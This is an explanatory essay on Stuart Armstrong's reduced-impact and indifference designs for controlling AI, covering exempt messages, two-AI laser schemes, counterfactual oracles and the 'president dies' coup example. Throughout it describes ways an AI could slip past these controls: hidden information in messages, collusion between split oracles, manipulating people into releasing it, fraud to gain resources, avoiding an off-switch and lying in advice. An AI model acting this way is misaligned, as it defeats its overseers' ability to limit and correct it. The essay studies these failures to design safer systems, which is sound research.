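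The exemption also covers publicity. People who receive working coordinates will believe that the AI produced them, so the news reports and the rush to build more AIs are the same in both worlds. This requires the message to be the only sign that the AI ran. Armstrong told a commenter on *Reduced impact AI* that there should be "no peeking" by other routes. If people later run a second AI because the first one worked, they must have learned of its success only through *O*.

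### What sends the message when the AI is off

The second half of the formula describes a world where the AI is off and the message exists anyway. If that could never happen, the condition would have a probability of zero and the formula would be meaningless. Armstrong therefore connects the output wire to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations produce a message when the AI is off.

If the coordinates are twelve digits long, the gas has a one-in-a-trillion chance of typing the right ones. The comparison still works however unlikely its condition is, as it did with the switch-on signal that almost never fails.

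Daniel Dewey pointed out a flaw. Suppose the switch-on signal fails and a sensible message comes out. The gas may have typed it by luck, or a cosmic ray may have started the AI by another route. If the chance of such a cosmic ray is one in 10¹⁵, the gas is the likelier explanation for a twelve-digit message by a factor of a thousand, but for a thirty-digit message the stray AI is likelier by a factor of 10¹⁵. In that case the "off" world would contain a running AI, and a takeover might go unpenalised because the baseline included one too.

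Armstrong fixed this by replacing *O* in the second half of the formula with *Õ*, the same message typed by the gas and nothing else. The AI has to understand enough physics to distinguish *O* from *Õ*. Armstrong and Levinstein's later formula has *O* in both places, but it needs the same reading.

### The content of the message is still dangerous

This penalty blocks every route to influence except the message, and it doesn't limit what the message can do. Suppose that *O* is a computer program that takes over the world when somebody runs it. In the comparison world, the gas has typed the same program by chance, and somebody runs it with the same result. The two worlds match, so the AI incurs no penalty. For this reason, Armstrong described his design as an AI with "no back channels" rather than a truly low-impact one.

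The obvious precaution is to keep the message short. Two six-digit numbers can do nothing except aim the laser, although some settings would aim it at the Earth. Commenters found subtler problems. One suggested that the AI might only chip the comet, so that a fragment destroyed a city. Armstrong replied that an AI with the goal of saving everyone would gain nothing from this. Another reader had met people who could argue lucidly that destroying a city would benefit humanity. Someone else imagined the AI breaking the comet into a dust cloud that hid the Earth from the rest of the universe, making the AI's later activities harder to detect. The dust would be exempt from the impact penalty because it would be a result of *O*.

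Even a short message can carry extra information in the timing of its signals, so the same commenter wanted the channel to have no more capacity than the task requires. For some tasks, even that much capacity is too much. If people ask how to build a moon laser within twelve months, any useful answer is long enough to hide a lot of extra information. They could split the question among several AIs, but the AIs might coordinate their answers.

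Armstrong agreed that the channel "needs to be controlled in other ways". He also considered applying a reduced penalty, instead of none, to effects that pass through *O*, but did not work out how.

### Exempting an announced result

Armstrong and Levinstein's other method restricts the message as well. They replace the gas with a source of coherent messages, such as a person, a chatbot, a less intelligent AI or a random selection of messages from the internet. A coherent message is then no longer a sign that the AI ran.

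With no exemption at all, the AI would do best to imitate this stand-in perfectly. That might be safe, but it would be no more useful than asking the stand-in. The designers therefore exempt a result. In the simplest example, they ask for investment advice, and if their fortune has grown tenfold a year later, they announce that the AI's advice was good. Call this announcement *A*. The penalty becomes

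*R* = max |P(*V* | on, *A*) − P(*V* | off, *A*)|

Armstrong and Levinstein use a choice among 1,000 stocks to make the probabilities exact. The AI recommends a stock if it is on, and a random selector picks one if it is off. *A* is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others. A random pick has one chance in 1,000 of being the best, so P(*A* | off) = 1/1000.

To see what this does to the AI's choices, suppose that the AI is 90% sure that stock 417 will come first, and that it scores 1 if its pick wins and 0 otherwise. It could also seize control of the market and force its pick to the top. (The 90% and the takeover are invented for illustration.)

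| Plan | Chance that the pick wins | *R* with no exemption | *R* given *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend stock 417 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Seize the market | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the exemption, the penalty for giving good advice is almost as large as the penalty for seizing the market, because a winning pick is so unusual when the AI is off. The AI gives the advice only if the penalty weight *μ* is between about 0.99 and 1.00, a narrow range that designers are unlikely to hit. With the exemption, any *μ* between about 0.11 and 9 works.

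The exemption works because it compares the AI's successful advice with a lucky guess. In both worlds, somebody bought the stock that came first and the owners got rich. The AI only made this outcome 900 times as likely. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it pushes the world towards something that could have happened anyway. The exemption does not cover taking over the stock exchange, because a random selector that picked the winning stock would not have done that.

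The remaining penalty of 0.10 comes from the AI's uncertainty. The winner is always stock 417 when the AI's recommendation wins, but only 90% of the time when a random pick wins. An AI less sure of its forecast would incur a larger penalty for giving it.

### Why the announcement belongs in the penalty and not in the goal

An announcement is easy to recognise, unlike "make us richer in the way we intended", which is hard to define. But the announcement would be a disastrous goal, because an AI told to bring about *A* could threaten the announcer, forge the broadcast or take over the company that makes it, all without making a good stock pick.

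In the world without the AI, nobody has a strong reason to fake the announcement, so an announcement that the pick won is nearly always true. Armstrong and Levinstein use *A* only to select such worlds. The AI then has to make the actual world resemble them, and a world where the announcer had been threatened would not resemble them.

The argument weakens as P(*A* | off) gets smaller. Suppose people make the announcement by mistake or fraud once in 100,000 cases. A random stock pick succeeds once in 1,000, so about 99% of announcements in the world without the AI are true. Now suppose *A* reports a feat with only one chance in 10 million of happening without the AI. About 99% of the announcements would then be false. Most of the comparison worlds would involve error or fraud, so the penalty would do little to discourage the AI from producing more of either.

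The same reasoning applies to real successes. If war is announced to have ended everywhere, and no AI was involved, the most likely explanation may be that somebody conquered the planet. Compared with that, an AI that conquered the planet would look fairly ordinary. Dewey's objection to the noisy gas also rests on the tendency of very improbable events to have strange explanations. Armstrong could repair the gas design by specifying the one permitted cause of the message. Success in the stock market has too many possible causes for that, so Armstrong and Levinstein want *A* to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI.

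### The best advice a person could have given

The announced result developed from an earlier design. Armstrong's index *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015) groups two posts under the heading "High impact from low impact, best advice". In *The AI, the best human advisor* (July 2015), the stand-in is a *whole brain emulation*, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. The emulation is in the same sealed box as the AI and sends its own message if the AI sends none. Since nobody can yet build such an emulation, Armstrong also mentions a human volunteer who is willing to die or take amnesia pills afterwards.

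The task is to make the operators ten million dollars in a year. The emulation thinks for what feels to it like three weeks, and Armstrong supposes that this gives it a 0.1% chance of producing advice that works. The AI could succeed almost every time. If the operators get rich, that is therefore evidence of about 1,000 to 1 that the advice came from the AI rather than the emulation. The design exempts this evidence from the penalty but still penalises any further sign of the AI that somebody could find fifty years later, given that the operators got rich.

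This is roughly like asking the emulation the same question a thousand times and knowing in advance which answer will work. Armstrong hoped that such an AI would always give the best advice a human could give. He expected it to be safe because a sensible person with three weeks to think, and instructions to avoid anything crazy, is very unlikely to write a message that destroys the world. He also required the AI to choose a message that the emulation had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending.

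The floor cannot apply to exact wording, because any particular page of text is far less probable than the floor. It would have to apply to a type of advice, such as buying a certain company's shares, and the AI might still hide something in the choice of words. Armstrong's *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015) avoids much of this problem. He had realised that the whole brain emulation (WBE) was needed only to make the AI's message believable as the work of something else. For short answers a chatbot would do, and the AI would then be the "luckiest chatbot" instead of the best human advisor. The example of the thousand stocks first appeared in this post. In it, a list of fixed answers replaces free text, and the probabilities are exact. Armstrong also suggested letting internet users submit answers and having the AI choose the best.

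| Design | What the penalty takes as given | Stand-in when the AI is off | What limits the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt message | The message itself | Noisy gas | Nothing |
| Announced result | An announcement of success | Person, chatbot or random pick | It must work as a lucky message from the stand-in would |
| Best advice | The success itself | Emulation or volunteer | As above, and the emulation must have had a 1-in-10,000 chance of sending it |

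Armstrong and Levinstein's version is simpler to specify because the AI only has to recognise an announcement, not wealth. The best-advice post explains more fully why the stand-in's messages should be safe, but readers questioned its explanation. One pointed out that the floor trades usefulness against risk, since a person might get rich through a plan that crashes the market. If one in ten of the emulation's successful plans worked that way, their combined probability would be 0.1% × 10% = 0.01%, which just meets the floor. Another reader doubted that a human would be any safer than an AI with the same power, but Armstrong's claim only requires the emulation to be unlikely to start a takeover with a single message.

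The design should work if the operators, the AI and the hypothetical future examiner all agree on how likely the operators are to get rich, both with the emulation's advice and without it. Armstrong thought disagreement might cause problems, and he put off working out a version that allows for it.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought most of this setup unnecessary. Commenting on Armstrong's chatbot post, he proposed using the AI's output as intended 96% of the time and spending the other 4% on four kinds of test. Two of them penalise side effects. The operators either leave the AI off or run it and shred its output, and the AI pays a penalty if a hypothetical observer could tell which they did. In the other two, an evaluator sees either the AI's answer or a person's before the operators shred both, and the AI is penalised if the evaluator could tell them apart. This requires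 neither a person in a box nor a fixed list of answers. But the evaluator's test rewards the AI for imitating people, and does not by itself pick out the rare human answer that would succeed.

Armstrong also warned against asking for too large a result, because the AI could hide other effects inside it. Deflecting an asteroid is a hard case for this reason, and also because a random choice is so unlikely to succeed. If the laser has a million possible settings and the stand-in picks one at random, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the asteroid, a hundred times below Armstrong's floor. If the asteroid did miss the Earth, a mistake in its predicted orbit might be a better explanation than a lucky shot.

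## Two AIs that each act as if the other were off

A random laser setting almost never hits the asteroid, so exempting an announced success works badly for this task. Armstrong's two-AI design uses the same fact by splitting the coordinates between two AIs, so each half is nearly useless without the other. It exempts nothing from the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein call the AIs Alice and Bob. The design works as follows:

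1. Alice scores points for giving the correct x-coordinate, and Bob for giving the correct y-coordinate.
2. Alice's utility depends only on worlds in which Bob's coordinate never reaches the laser. This is Alice's assumed condition, C. In these worlds the usual impact penalty applies. In all other worlds Alice's utility is a fixed number, whatever happens.
3. Bob's utility is the mirror image. It depends only on worlds in which Alice's coordinate never arrives.
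4. Both AIs send their coordinates. Almost certainly both arrive, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

The laser lacks a correct second coordinate in both versions of the setup. In Armstrong's original version, this is because a random event scrambles the other AI's message, and in the later version it is because the other AI never switches on.

### What each AI's answer is worth

Suppose the laser has 1,000 settings on each axis and only one of the million combinations hits the asteroid. A random shot has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If Alice supplies the correct x but y is random, the chance rises to one in a thousand. The asteroid still strikes the Earth 999 times out of 1,000, so Alice's answer has very little impact under C.

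The table compares Alice with a single AI that supplies both coordinates. Suppose that each is 99% sure of its calculation, and that it could become certain by taking over the world's telescopes and computers. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

| | One AI gives both coordinates | Alice gives x, assuming C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deflection, AI off | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance of deflection, honest answer | 0.99 | 0.00099 |
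| *R* for the honest answer | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| *R* for the takeover | 1 | 1 |
| Safe values of *μ* | practically none | about 0.01 to 1,000 |

The single AI again has no usable range of weights. For Alice, the penalty for the honest answer is about a thousandth of the penalty for the takeover, so designers can choose from a wide range of weights.

The actual chance of a rescue depends on how often both AIs run. If each is on with probability 0.999, both are on with probability 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. Designers can raise this probability by making failures rarer, and Alice's choice stays the same as long as a failure remains possible.

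### Why indifference works like a belief

Write *U*(*a* | C) for the utility Alice expects from action *a* in the C-worlds, after the penalty, and *k* for the fixed utility everywhere else. Alice's overall expected utility is

EU(*a*) = P(C) · *U*(*a* | C) + P(not-C) · *k*

If Alice cannot affect the probability of C, the second term is the same for every action. The first term is *U*(*a* | C) multiplied by a positive number that is also the same for every action. The best action overall is therefore the one with the highest *U*(*a* | C), which is what an AI certain of C would choose.

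If *μ* = 10, P(C) = 0.001 and *k* = 5, then under C the honest answer is worth 0.98, doing nothing is worth 0 and the takeover is worth −9. Overall, they are worth 4.99598, 4.995 and 4.986, respectively. The differences are a thousand times smaller than under C, but the order is the same.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves this equivalence for agents that act over many steps. It compares an agent certain that a coin will land tails with an agent whose reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads. Both would bet on tails at any odds, the second because losing the bet would not lower its reward.

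The main example is a robot that gives wristbands to people entering a concert and later serves drinks. It earns a point for serving somebody with a wristband. It loses a point for asking to see someone's ID or for making a wristband decision that a human check finds to be wrong. Humans check 1% of people at random and correct any mistakes. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's looks indicate their age correctly two-thirds of the time.

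With the ordinary reward, the robot gives everyone a wristband, because this scores 0.99 per visitor and going by looks scores about 0.50. If its reward is instead fixed at zero whenever no human checks, the robot goes by looks, as if it expected a check on every visitor, although it knows that 99% will go unchecked. When a human does check a visitor who looks too young, giving a wristband gains a point one time in three and loses a point two times in three, for an average of −1/3, while withholding it averages 0.

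Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* generalises this. Doubling an AI's stakes in the worlds where an event happens has the same effect on its choices as doubling the odds of that event. Indifference is the extreme case, where the designers multiply the stakes in the not-C worlds by zero. Armstrong preferred changing the utility because false beliefs may not last. If designers gave an AI a starting belief that a fair coin lands heads two times in three, enough flips would correct that belief. An AI with doubled stakes on heads would keep betting the same way, however much it learned about the coin.

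The equivalence fails if the AI can influence C. If *k* were 0, Alice could raise its expected utility from about 0.001 to 0.98 by cutting Bob's wire, and the asteroid would hit. If *k* were 5, Alice would gain by making sure Bob's message arrived. It could use drastic means, because the penalty does not apply in worlds where the message arrives.

Designers could try to set *k* equal to the utility Alice expects under C, but they would need access to Alice's own probability estimates. Later events could also make the AI care whether C happens. For example, if C depends on a coin flip and somebody the AI dislikes bets on heads, the AI has a reason to prefer tails, even if it had none before.

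### False thermodynamic miracles

The design therefore needs a condition that the AI can neither cause nor prevent. Armstrong again sends Bob's coordinate along a wire running through a noisy gas. There is a tiny chance that the gas molecules replace the coordinate with a random message. Armstrong calls such an event a *thermodynamic miracle*, because it requires an enormous number of molecules to move in concert by chance. C is the event that Bob's coordinate is replaced in this way.

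The random message will sometimes be identical to the original. To an observer, this looks the same as a message that got through, so nothing Alice sees coming out of the wire can rule out C. In the actual world there was no miracle, but Alice still acts as if there had been one, because its actions affect its utility only in the miracle worlds. Armstrong calls this a *false thermodynamic miracle*.

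In his own example, a signal switches on a second AI with a code of 100 binary digits. Random noise would produce this code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Before the signal is due, the first AI acts as if the second will almost certainly stay off. After the code gets through, it acts as if noise had happened to produce exactly that code. It knows in advance that it will almost certainly have to change course, but it has no reason to prepare, because it is indifferent to nearly all the worlds where this happens.

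For the laser, this means that neither AI should see the other's coordinate before sending its own. If Alice saw the correct y come out of the wire, the only C-worlds left would be those in which the gas produced it by chance, and in those worlds a correct x saves the Earth. If Alice then calculated its penalty, *R* would be close to 1 instead of 0.001, and Alice would withhold the coordinate.

A spontaneous event also avoids an ambiguity in asking what would happen if Bob's message were lost. Armstrong's later post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* distinguishes four readings of "if things had been different". In one, the AI treats the difference as evidence. If Bob were off, the most likely reason might be a power cut, so Alice would plan for a world without electricity. In another, the AI imagines changing only that fact, not its causes. The two readings give nearly the same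 answer for a random event in a gas, because there is no larger cause for Alice to infer.

People might still behave strangely in such a world, and Alice has to forecast their behaviour to calculate its penalty. *Humans get different counterfactuals* warns that people who witnessed a one-in-a-billion event might decide that their model of reality was wrong, or try again. A second attempt would undermine the laser design. If people had a 10% chance of recovering the y-coordinate after losing Bob's message, the *R* of Alice's correct answer would rise to about 0.1, and the highest safe *μ* would fall from about 1,000 to about 10.

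The post's solution is to add an ordinary fault that has the same visible effect one time in a hundred. People who saw a lost message would then blame the ordinary fault, wrongly in only about one in ten million cases. Since the fault is common enough to plan for, they could also commit in advance to not trying again. But this commitment is awkward, because with such a fault on each wire, at least one message would be lost 2% of the time, and people would then have to let the asteroid hit the Earth. Alice might well predict that they would break their promise.

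### Would the AI see through it?

Several readers of Armstrong's post thought the design relied on outsmarting the AI. One expected a clever AI to suspect a trick and, if its suspicion was strong enough, give a wrong coordinate. Armstrong replied that indifference involves no deception. Alice can know the whole design, including that Bob is almost certainly on, and still make the same choice.

Readers raised a similar objection to Armstrong's *An Oracle standard trick*, which applies indifference to a question-answering AI. One of them thought it a bad idea to separate what an AI believes from how it acts, and expected the AI to become fragile or fall into a catatonic state. Armstrong replied that the unusual part lies in what the AI values, while its way of making decisions is normal. He thought an AI that rewrote itself was much more likely to preserve its values than an odd decision procedure.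 (Designers who instead want the AI to hold a false belief face different problems, which come later.)

Armstrong and Levinstein allow each AI to be "nearly indifferent" to worlds where the other is on, but the indifference has to be almost exact. With P(C) at 0.001, the honest answer adds only 0.00098 to Alice's expected utility. If some other action were worth just 0.001 more to Alice in the not-C worlds, it would outweigh this gain. The less likely C is, the smaller the preference that can outweigh the honest answer.

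Another reader asked why Alice needed to know about Bob at all, since people could just ask her for the x-coordinate. But an AI that expected someone else to supply the y-coordinate would foresee that the meteor would be deflected, and would withhold its answer. Asked what the two-AI design added to his earlier ideas, Armstrong said that "reduced impact" and "false belief" both seemed easier to define than "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact on the world". He hoped that combining the first two would achieve the effect of the third.

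### Questions that do not split neatly

The laser happens to need two numbers, each of which is nearly useless alone. A commenter showed how to split the answer to a yes-or-no question Q in a similar way. The method uses an unimportant yes-or-no problem H that AIs can solve and people cannot, and that is equally likely to have either answer. Bob reports the answer to H, and Alice reports whether Q and H have different answers. If Bob says yes and Alice says the answers differ, the answer to Q is no.

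Each AI assumes that the other's message will be a coin flip, so it expects the combined answer to be right half the time whether its own report is true or false. A truthful report therefore has even less effect than in the laser design, where a correct x still improves the odds a thousandfold. H has to be too hard for people to solve, because anyone who could solve it could work out Q from Alice's report alone.

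Splitting an answer between AIs usually risks collusion. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten binary digits to express. If people consider five digits the longest safe message, they might ask two AIs for five digits each. But if they can check the answer only after combining the halves, the AIs might each send half of a dangerous message that gets both of them released. Alice and Bob have no such incentive, because the combined message exists only if both halves arrive, and in that case each AI's utility is fixed.

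Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another. This would remove a motive to cooperate but would not limit their combined effect. In the laser design, for example, Alice and Bob save the planet even though each is indifferent to the other's contribution.

### Harms that need a surviving Earth

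One commenter found a flaw unrelated to deception. Under C the asteroid almost certainly hits, so harms that would appear only after the impact date hardly count. The commenter imagined an AI funding more computing hardware through a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. To keep its impact low, the AI would recruit only people who would otherwise have saved the money and would not want it back before the asteroid arrived.

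In the earlier example, this problem greatly shrinks the safe range for *μ*. Suppose that the extra hardware makes Alice certain of its x-coordinate instead of 99% sure, and that the collapse of the scheme would wreck the economy some time after the impact date. Under C, the Earth survives only once in 1,000 cases, so *R* is 0.001 with the scheme and 0.000989 without it. Running the scheme raises the score by 0.01 and adds 0.000011 × *μ* to the penalty. Alice therefore runs it for any *μ* below about 900, and the fraud continues in the actual world, where the Earth survives. The safe range, which began at 0.01, now runs only from about 900 to 1,000.

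Nobody in the discussion answered this objection. Including variables from before the impact date in the penalty would catch schemes that do visible damage early, but this one does none until then. The best protection is to limit what the AI can do. An AI that can only send a three-digit number cannot easily start a Ponzi scheme, but one that can hire people or make trades could.

### The counterfactual oracle

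The same mechanism works more cleanly in an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. People's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome, so an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts may choose a self-fulfilling one. It might also use its answer to manipulate people into releasing it. In *An Oracle standard trick*, Armstrong recommended sending every oracle's answers through a noisy channel and making the oracle indifferent to worlds where somebody reads them.

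Armstrong and O'Rourke turned this into a procedure that designers could train. Most of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero and people then read its answer. Occasionally an *erasure* occurs, and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle's accuracy. If *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

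*I* · −(*F* − *o*)²

The oracle does best by giving the average value it expects *F* to have if nobody reads its answer. The condition C that it assumes is that its answer is erased. It would gain nothing by persuading people to release it, because they read its answer only when its reward is already fixed at zero.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the predictions were erased unseen, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When the public saw a prediction, the company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would normally make 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. An oracle scored on published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then make 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero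 when predictions were erased but not when people saw them, because its forecasts did not account for their own effect on profits.

That is a drawback for stock forecasts but an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the answers to become false once they act on them. A counterfactual oracle could predict that an asteroid will strike if nobody reads its forecast, and its readers could then deflect the asteroid.

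*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram of what affects what to explain why the design is safe. The oracle's answer influences the actual world, but no arrow leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to steer events. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the AI uses for planning, so people need not lose any real answers.

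The original procedure depends on what people do after an erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment even though they never saw the answer, or the automatic system has no result to score the answer against. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The laser design has the same weakness when people can recover Bob's coordinate by trying again.

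A commenter on the 2015 version raised a further difficulty, which comes from regular use. If companies and armies came to rely on an oracle, they would suddenly lose an important adviser in a world without its next answer. The oracle would forecast the resulting confusion rather than the ordinary life people wanted to know about. Its next answer might therefore be less relevant if its past answers had been very useful.

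### Robots that can see each other

So far, Alice and Bob only send numbers. If they are robots that move around, each will notice that the other is active. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the design to break down then, because each robot has to act as if the other were off while watching it work. It would look for complicated explanations of what it sees, and its behaviour would become undefined.

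Suppose that Alice sees Bob adjusting the laser. In the worlds that matter to Alice, Bob is off, so something else must explain what it sees. Say there is a one-in-a-million chance that its camera has failed in a way that produces this picture, and a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody has secretly built a copy of Bob. Indifference makes Alice act on the less improbable explanation, as if its camera were almost certainly broken. It might then drive straight into Bob, or spend the remaining time on repairs.

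Defining C as a miracle on Bob's switch-on wire would give Alice a definite explanation, that the noise happened to produce the right code. But Alice would then act as if Bob were really on. It would foresee that the two coordinates together would save the Earth, and would withhold its own coordinate because of the impact penalty. Designers can keep the robots apart for a task like aiming a laser, but most useful work in the world gives an AI some evidence about whether C holds.

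### A robot that behaves well only under C

Alice can also cause harm without learning anything about Bob. It might build a robot to send the coordinate, and the robot may be safe only if C holds, which is the loophole described in Armstrong's follow-up post. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a plan under which nothing happens if the other AI is off, but a nuclear war starts if it is on.

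| Robot's plan | If C holds | If C fails | Worth to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the coordinate and stop | Low impact | Asteroid deflected | 0.98 |
| Give the coordinate only under C | Low impact | Nuclear war | 0.98 |
| The same, with slightly better aim under C | Low impact | Nuclear war | 0.981 |

The last column gives the value of each plan under C, the only thing that affects Alice's choice. The first two plans are tied, so chance or some detail of Alice's programming decides between them. The third beats both. As with the coin bet, Alice would accept any loss in the not-C worlds for the smallest gain in the C worlds.

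Such a gain can come from an ordinary plan. Suppose some of the robot's safety checks are needed only when Bob is on. Under C, they use time and memory for no benefit, so Alice has a reason to leave them out. The robot would then lack them in the actual world.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a related gap in an indifference scheme meant to compensate an AI for the reward it would lose by shutting down. In the version the paper tested, the AI could still gain by avoiding the off-switch, and it had no reliable incentive to give the same off-switch to subagents it built.

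Armstrong saw some hope in the fact that Alice cannot predict everything the robot will meet, even under C. Alice would therefore probably have to make the robot generally cautious instead of listing safe responses one by one. If such a robot behaved the same way whether or not C held, it would probably be safe in the actual world too. As a first fix, Armstrong proposed requiring that nobody studying Alice's output could tell that C had influenced it.

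## Why good behaviour under one condition does not carry over to another

Armstrong soon restated the problem of Alice's robot without asteroids, lasers or a second AI. Suppose the president of the United States may die of natural causes next 1 April. Designers have somehow built an AI that will be nice if the president dies that day. If the president lives, its behaviour is undefined and could be dangerous. The problem is to make the AI nice in that case too, without first defining "nice".

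The assumed condition C is the president's death, and not-C is the president's survival. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong explained that by "niceness" he had meant reduced impact "in a slight disguise". He avoided the more common word "friendly" because it suggests an AI that actively does good.

### A public event of middling size

Armstrong wanted an event, C, that mattered more than the flap of a butterfly's wing and less than an asteroid strike. If C were trivial, the worlds with and without it would be so similar that behaviour that was good in one would probably be good in the other. If C wrecked the planet, behaviour suited to worlds where it happened would have little relevance to worlds where it didn't. Good behaviour after a president's death does not guarantee good behaviour without it, though the inference seems plausible because the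 death changes who holds power but leaves most of ordinary life alone.

The event also had to be public, which makes thermodynamic miracles useless. In the laser design, C was such a miracle, a burst of noise that might happen to reproduce Bob's message exactly, so Alice couldn't rule it out from anything she saw. A president's death is much harder to reconcile with a world in which the president seems to be alive. One reader suggested a miracle that turns the vice-president into a copy of the president. Armstrong replied that he had deliberately chosen a case where the necessary miracle is extremely hard to define, because the designers would have to specify how the vice-president's body and brain changed and what happened to the dead president's body. The problem therefore covers an AI that can see whether C holds, and the laser design fails for such an AI.

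Another reader joked that the safe bet was to have the AI plot an assassination. The words "of natural causes" formally exclude this, because if the president were murdered, the AI would still be in the not-C case.

### The coup on 2 April

Armstrong added a warmongering vice-president to show how nice behaviour can go wrong outside C. The vice-president would start a nuclear war as president but is otherwise harmless. If the president dies on 1 April, the vice-president takes office and somebody has to remove them quickly to prevent the war, so launching a coup on 2 April is a nice thing for the AI to do.

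At least two rules would lead the AI to do this.

| Rule | President dies on 1 April | President lives |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a coup if the vice-president takes office | Coup on 2 April, no nuclear war | No coup |
| Launch a coup on 2 April | Coup on 2 April, no nuclear war | Coup against a government that threatened nobody |

The first rule is safe to carry over, and it would still work if the president survived April and died in June. An AI following the second rule would overthrow a living president without preventing anything.

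The two rules are equivalent under C because the vice-president is in office on 2 April in every C-world, so checking who is in office would always give the same answer. An AI built only for C-worlds has no reason to include the check, just as Alice had no reason to give its robot safety checks that matter only when Bob is on.

The coup is an awkward example of low impact. Preventing a nuclear war makes an enormous difference compared with leaving the AI off, so a strictly low-impact AI would not do it, for the same reason that it would withhold the asteroid's coordinates. One reader also found it distracting to think of a coup as nice. Armstrong explained that he could not choose something unambiguously nice because the behaviour had to be nice in one world and nasty in another. He suggested a more abstract alternative, a button with different effects in different worlds.

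The problem also arises with behaviour that really is low-impact. Suppose the AI manages accounts at the White House and cancels the president's phone line and security passes on 2 April. This is routine office work if the president died the day before, but if the president is alive, the AI has locked the head of the armed forces out of their communications.

### What behaviour under C leaves open

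An AI's behaviour can be written as a list that gives an action for every situation it might meet. Some situations arise only if the president dies (C) and others only if the president lives. If the designers know that the AI is nice under C, they know only about its behaviour in the first group, because they could change every action listed for the second without affecting what the AI does under C.

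Suppose just ten situations arise only under not-C, and the AI has four possible actions in each. There are then 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, lists of actions that are identical under C. If one action in each situation is dangerous, 3¹⁰ of these lists, or 59,049 (about 6%), avoid every danger. The designers don't pick a list at random, so their chance of success need not be 6%. But they need a reason to expect one of the safe lists, and the AI's behaviour under C doesn't provide it.

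More testing under C would not help. Suppose the designers think the two coup rules are equally likely and simulate the president's death 1,000 times. Both rules predict a coup on 2 April every time, so the designers should still think them equally likely afterwards.

Neth's *Gruesome predictions* explains why the same difficulty affects predictions in general. To work out the probability that the next emerald will be green, somebody who has seen only green emeralds also needs a *prior*, meaning the probabilities they assigned to the possibilities before they looked. Neth shows that even natural choices of prior run into problems. Here, the obvious choice of favouring simple rules could easily favour the dangerous rule, because "launch a coup on 2 April" is at least as simple as "launch a coup if the vice-president takes office".

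Making the AI behave identically in both worlds, as Armstrong suggested for Alice's robot in *High impact from low impact continued*, would not be enough either. The date rule produces the same behaviour in both worlds, which is why it is harmful in one of them. The safe rule produces a coup in one world and none in the other, because it depends on who is in office.

Anything the AI does before 1 April raises the same difficulty, because nobody yet knows whether the president will die. Moving troops into the capital in March, for example, may be a sensible precaution in the worlds where the president dies but a threat to a peaceful government in the others.

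So the designers cannot just tell the AI to ignore every difference between the two cases, but letting it respond to any difference would permit Alice's dangerous robot. They need a way to determine which differences should affect its behaviour. Armstrong considered hiding or overriding the fact that C is false, having the AI follow the spirit of a restriction, and limiting it to concepts that do not mention C.

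### Patches, advice and luck

One reader thought programmers could fix the coup problem with a few lines of code that would launch the coup only if the president was dead and would expire when the president left office. Armstrong agreed that they could patch this case if they knew about it. But he had invented the coup to illustrate a kind of mistake that could take countless other forms. Nobody could predict them all, so someone who fixed the coup problem might still overlook another, such as the phone line.

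The patch also requires the programmer to know what is nice under not-C. They add it because they can already see that a coup against a living president would be wrong. Each further patch needs another such judgement, so patching has the same weakness as a list of forbidden harms.

Another reader asked why people who could program an AI to be nice in one situation would not program it to be nice in all of them, since they would seem to have a solid definition of niceness and a way to make the AI stick to it. Armstrong pointed to *High impact from low impact*, where the impact penalty is supposed to keep the AI safe under C but would block the rescue if it also applied in the actual world. An AI that is nice only under a condition is therefore a realistic starting point, provided the penalty works as intended.

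A third suggestion was to ask the AI what a counterfactual version of itself, living in a world where the president had died, would advise it to do. The counterfactual AI is nice, so its advice should be nice too.

Asking the AI what its counterfactual self would advise fails because the counterfactual AI is only known to act nicely in its own world, and may not know what is nice in a different one. If it follows the date rule, its advice for 2 April is to launch a coup. The answer would also come from the actual AI, which might lie. Asking before 1 April might make a lie less likely, because the AI would not yet know whether C would hold, but the advice would be no better suited to a world where the president lives.

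Someone else questioned the assumption that the AI was nice under C, asking how the designers could know this. The AI might be nice only because the starting conditions happened to fit the program exactly, like a pencil balanced on its tip. If so, a small disturbance would end its niceness, even under C.

The thought experiment does not answer this, because it assumes the AI is nice under C. But the penalty gives a low-impact AI a reason to stay safe when details change, at least under C.

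It also matters whether the AI's niceness depends on the president's death or on the AI's belief in it. One reader imagined a program that checks an AI's design and starting conditions, and returns "nice" only when those conditions include the death. The reader assumed that such an AI would become nice once it thought the death probable enough. It might need to hold this belief for only an hour, or permanently. If the belief had to be permanent, somebody could end the AI's niceness six months later by convincing it that the president was alive, and the reader concluded that the basis of its niceness would then be suspect.

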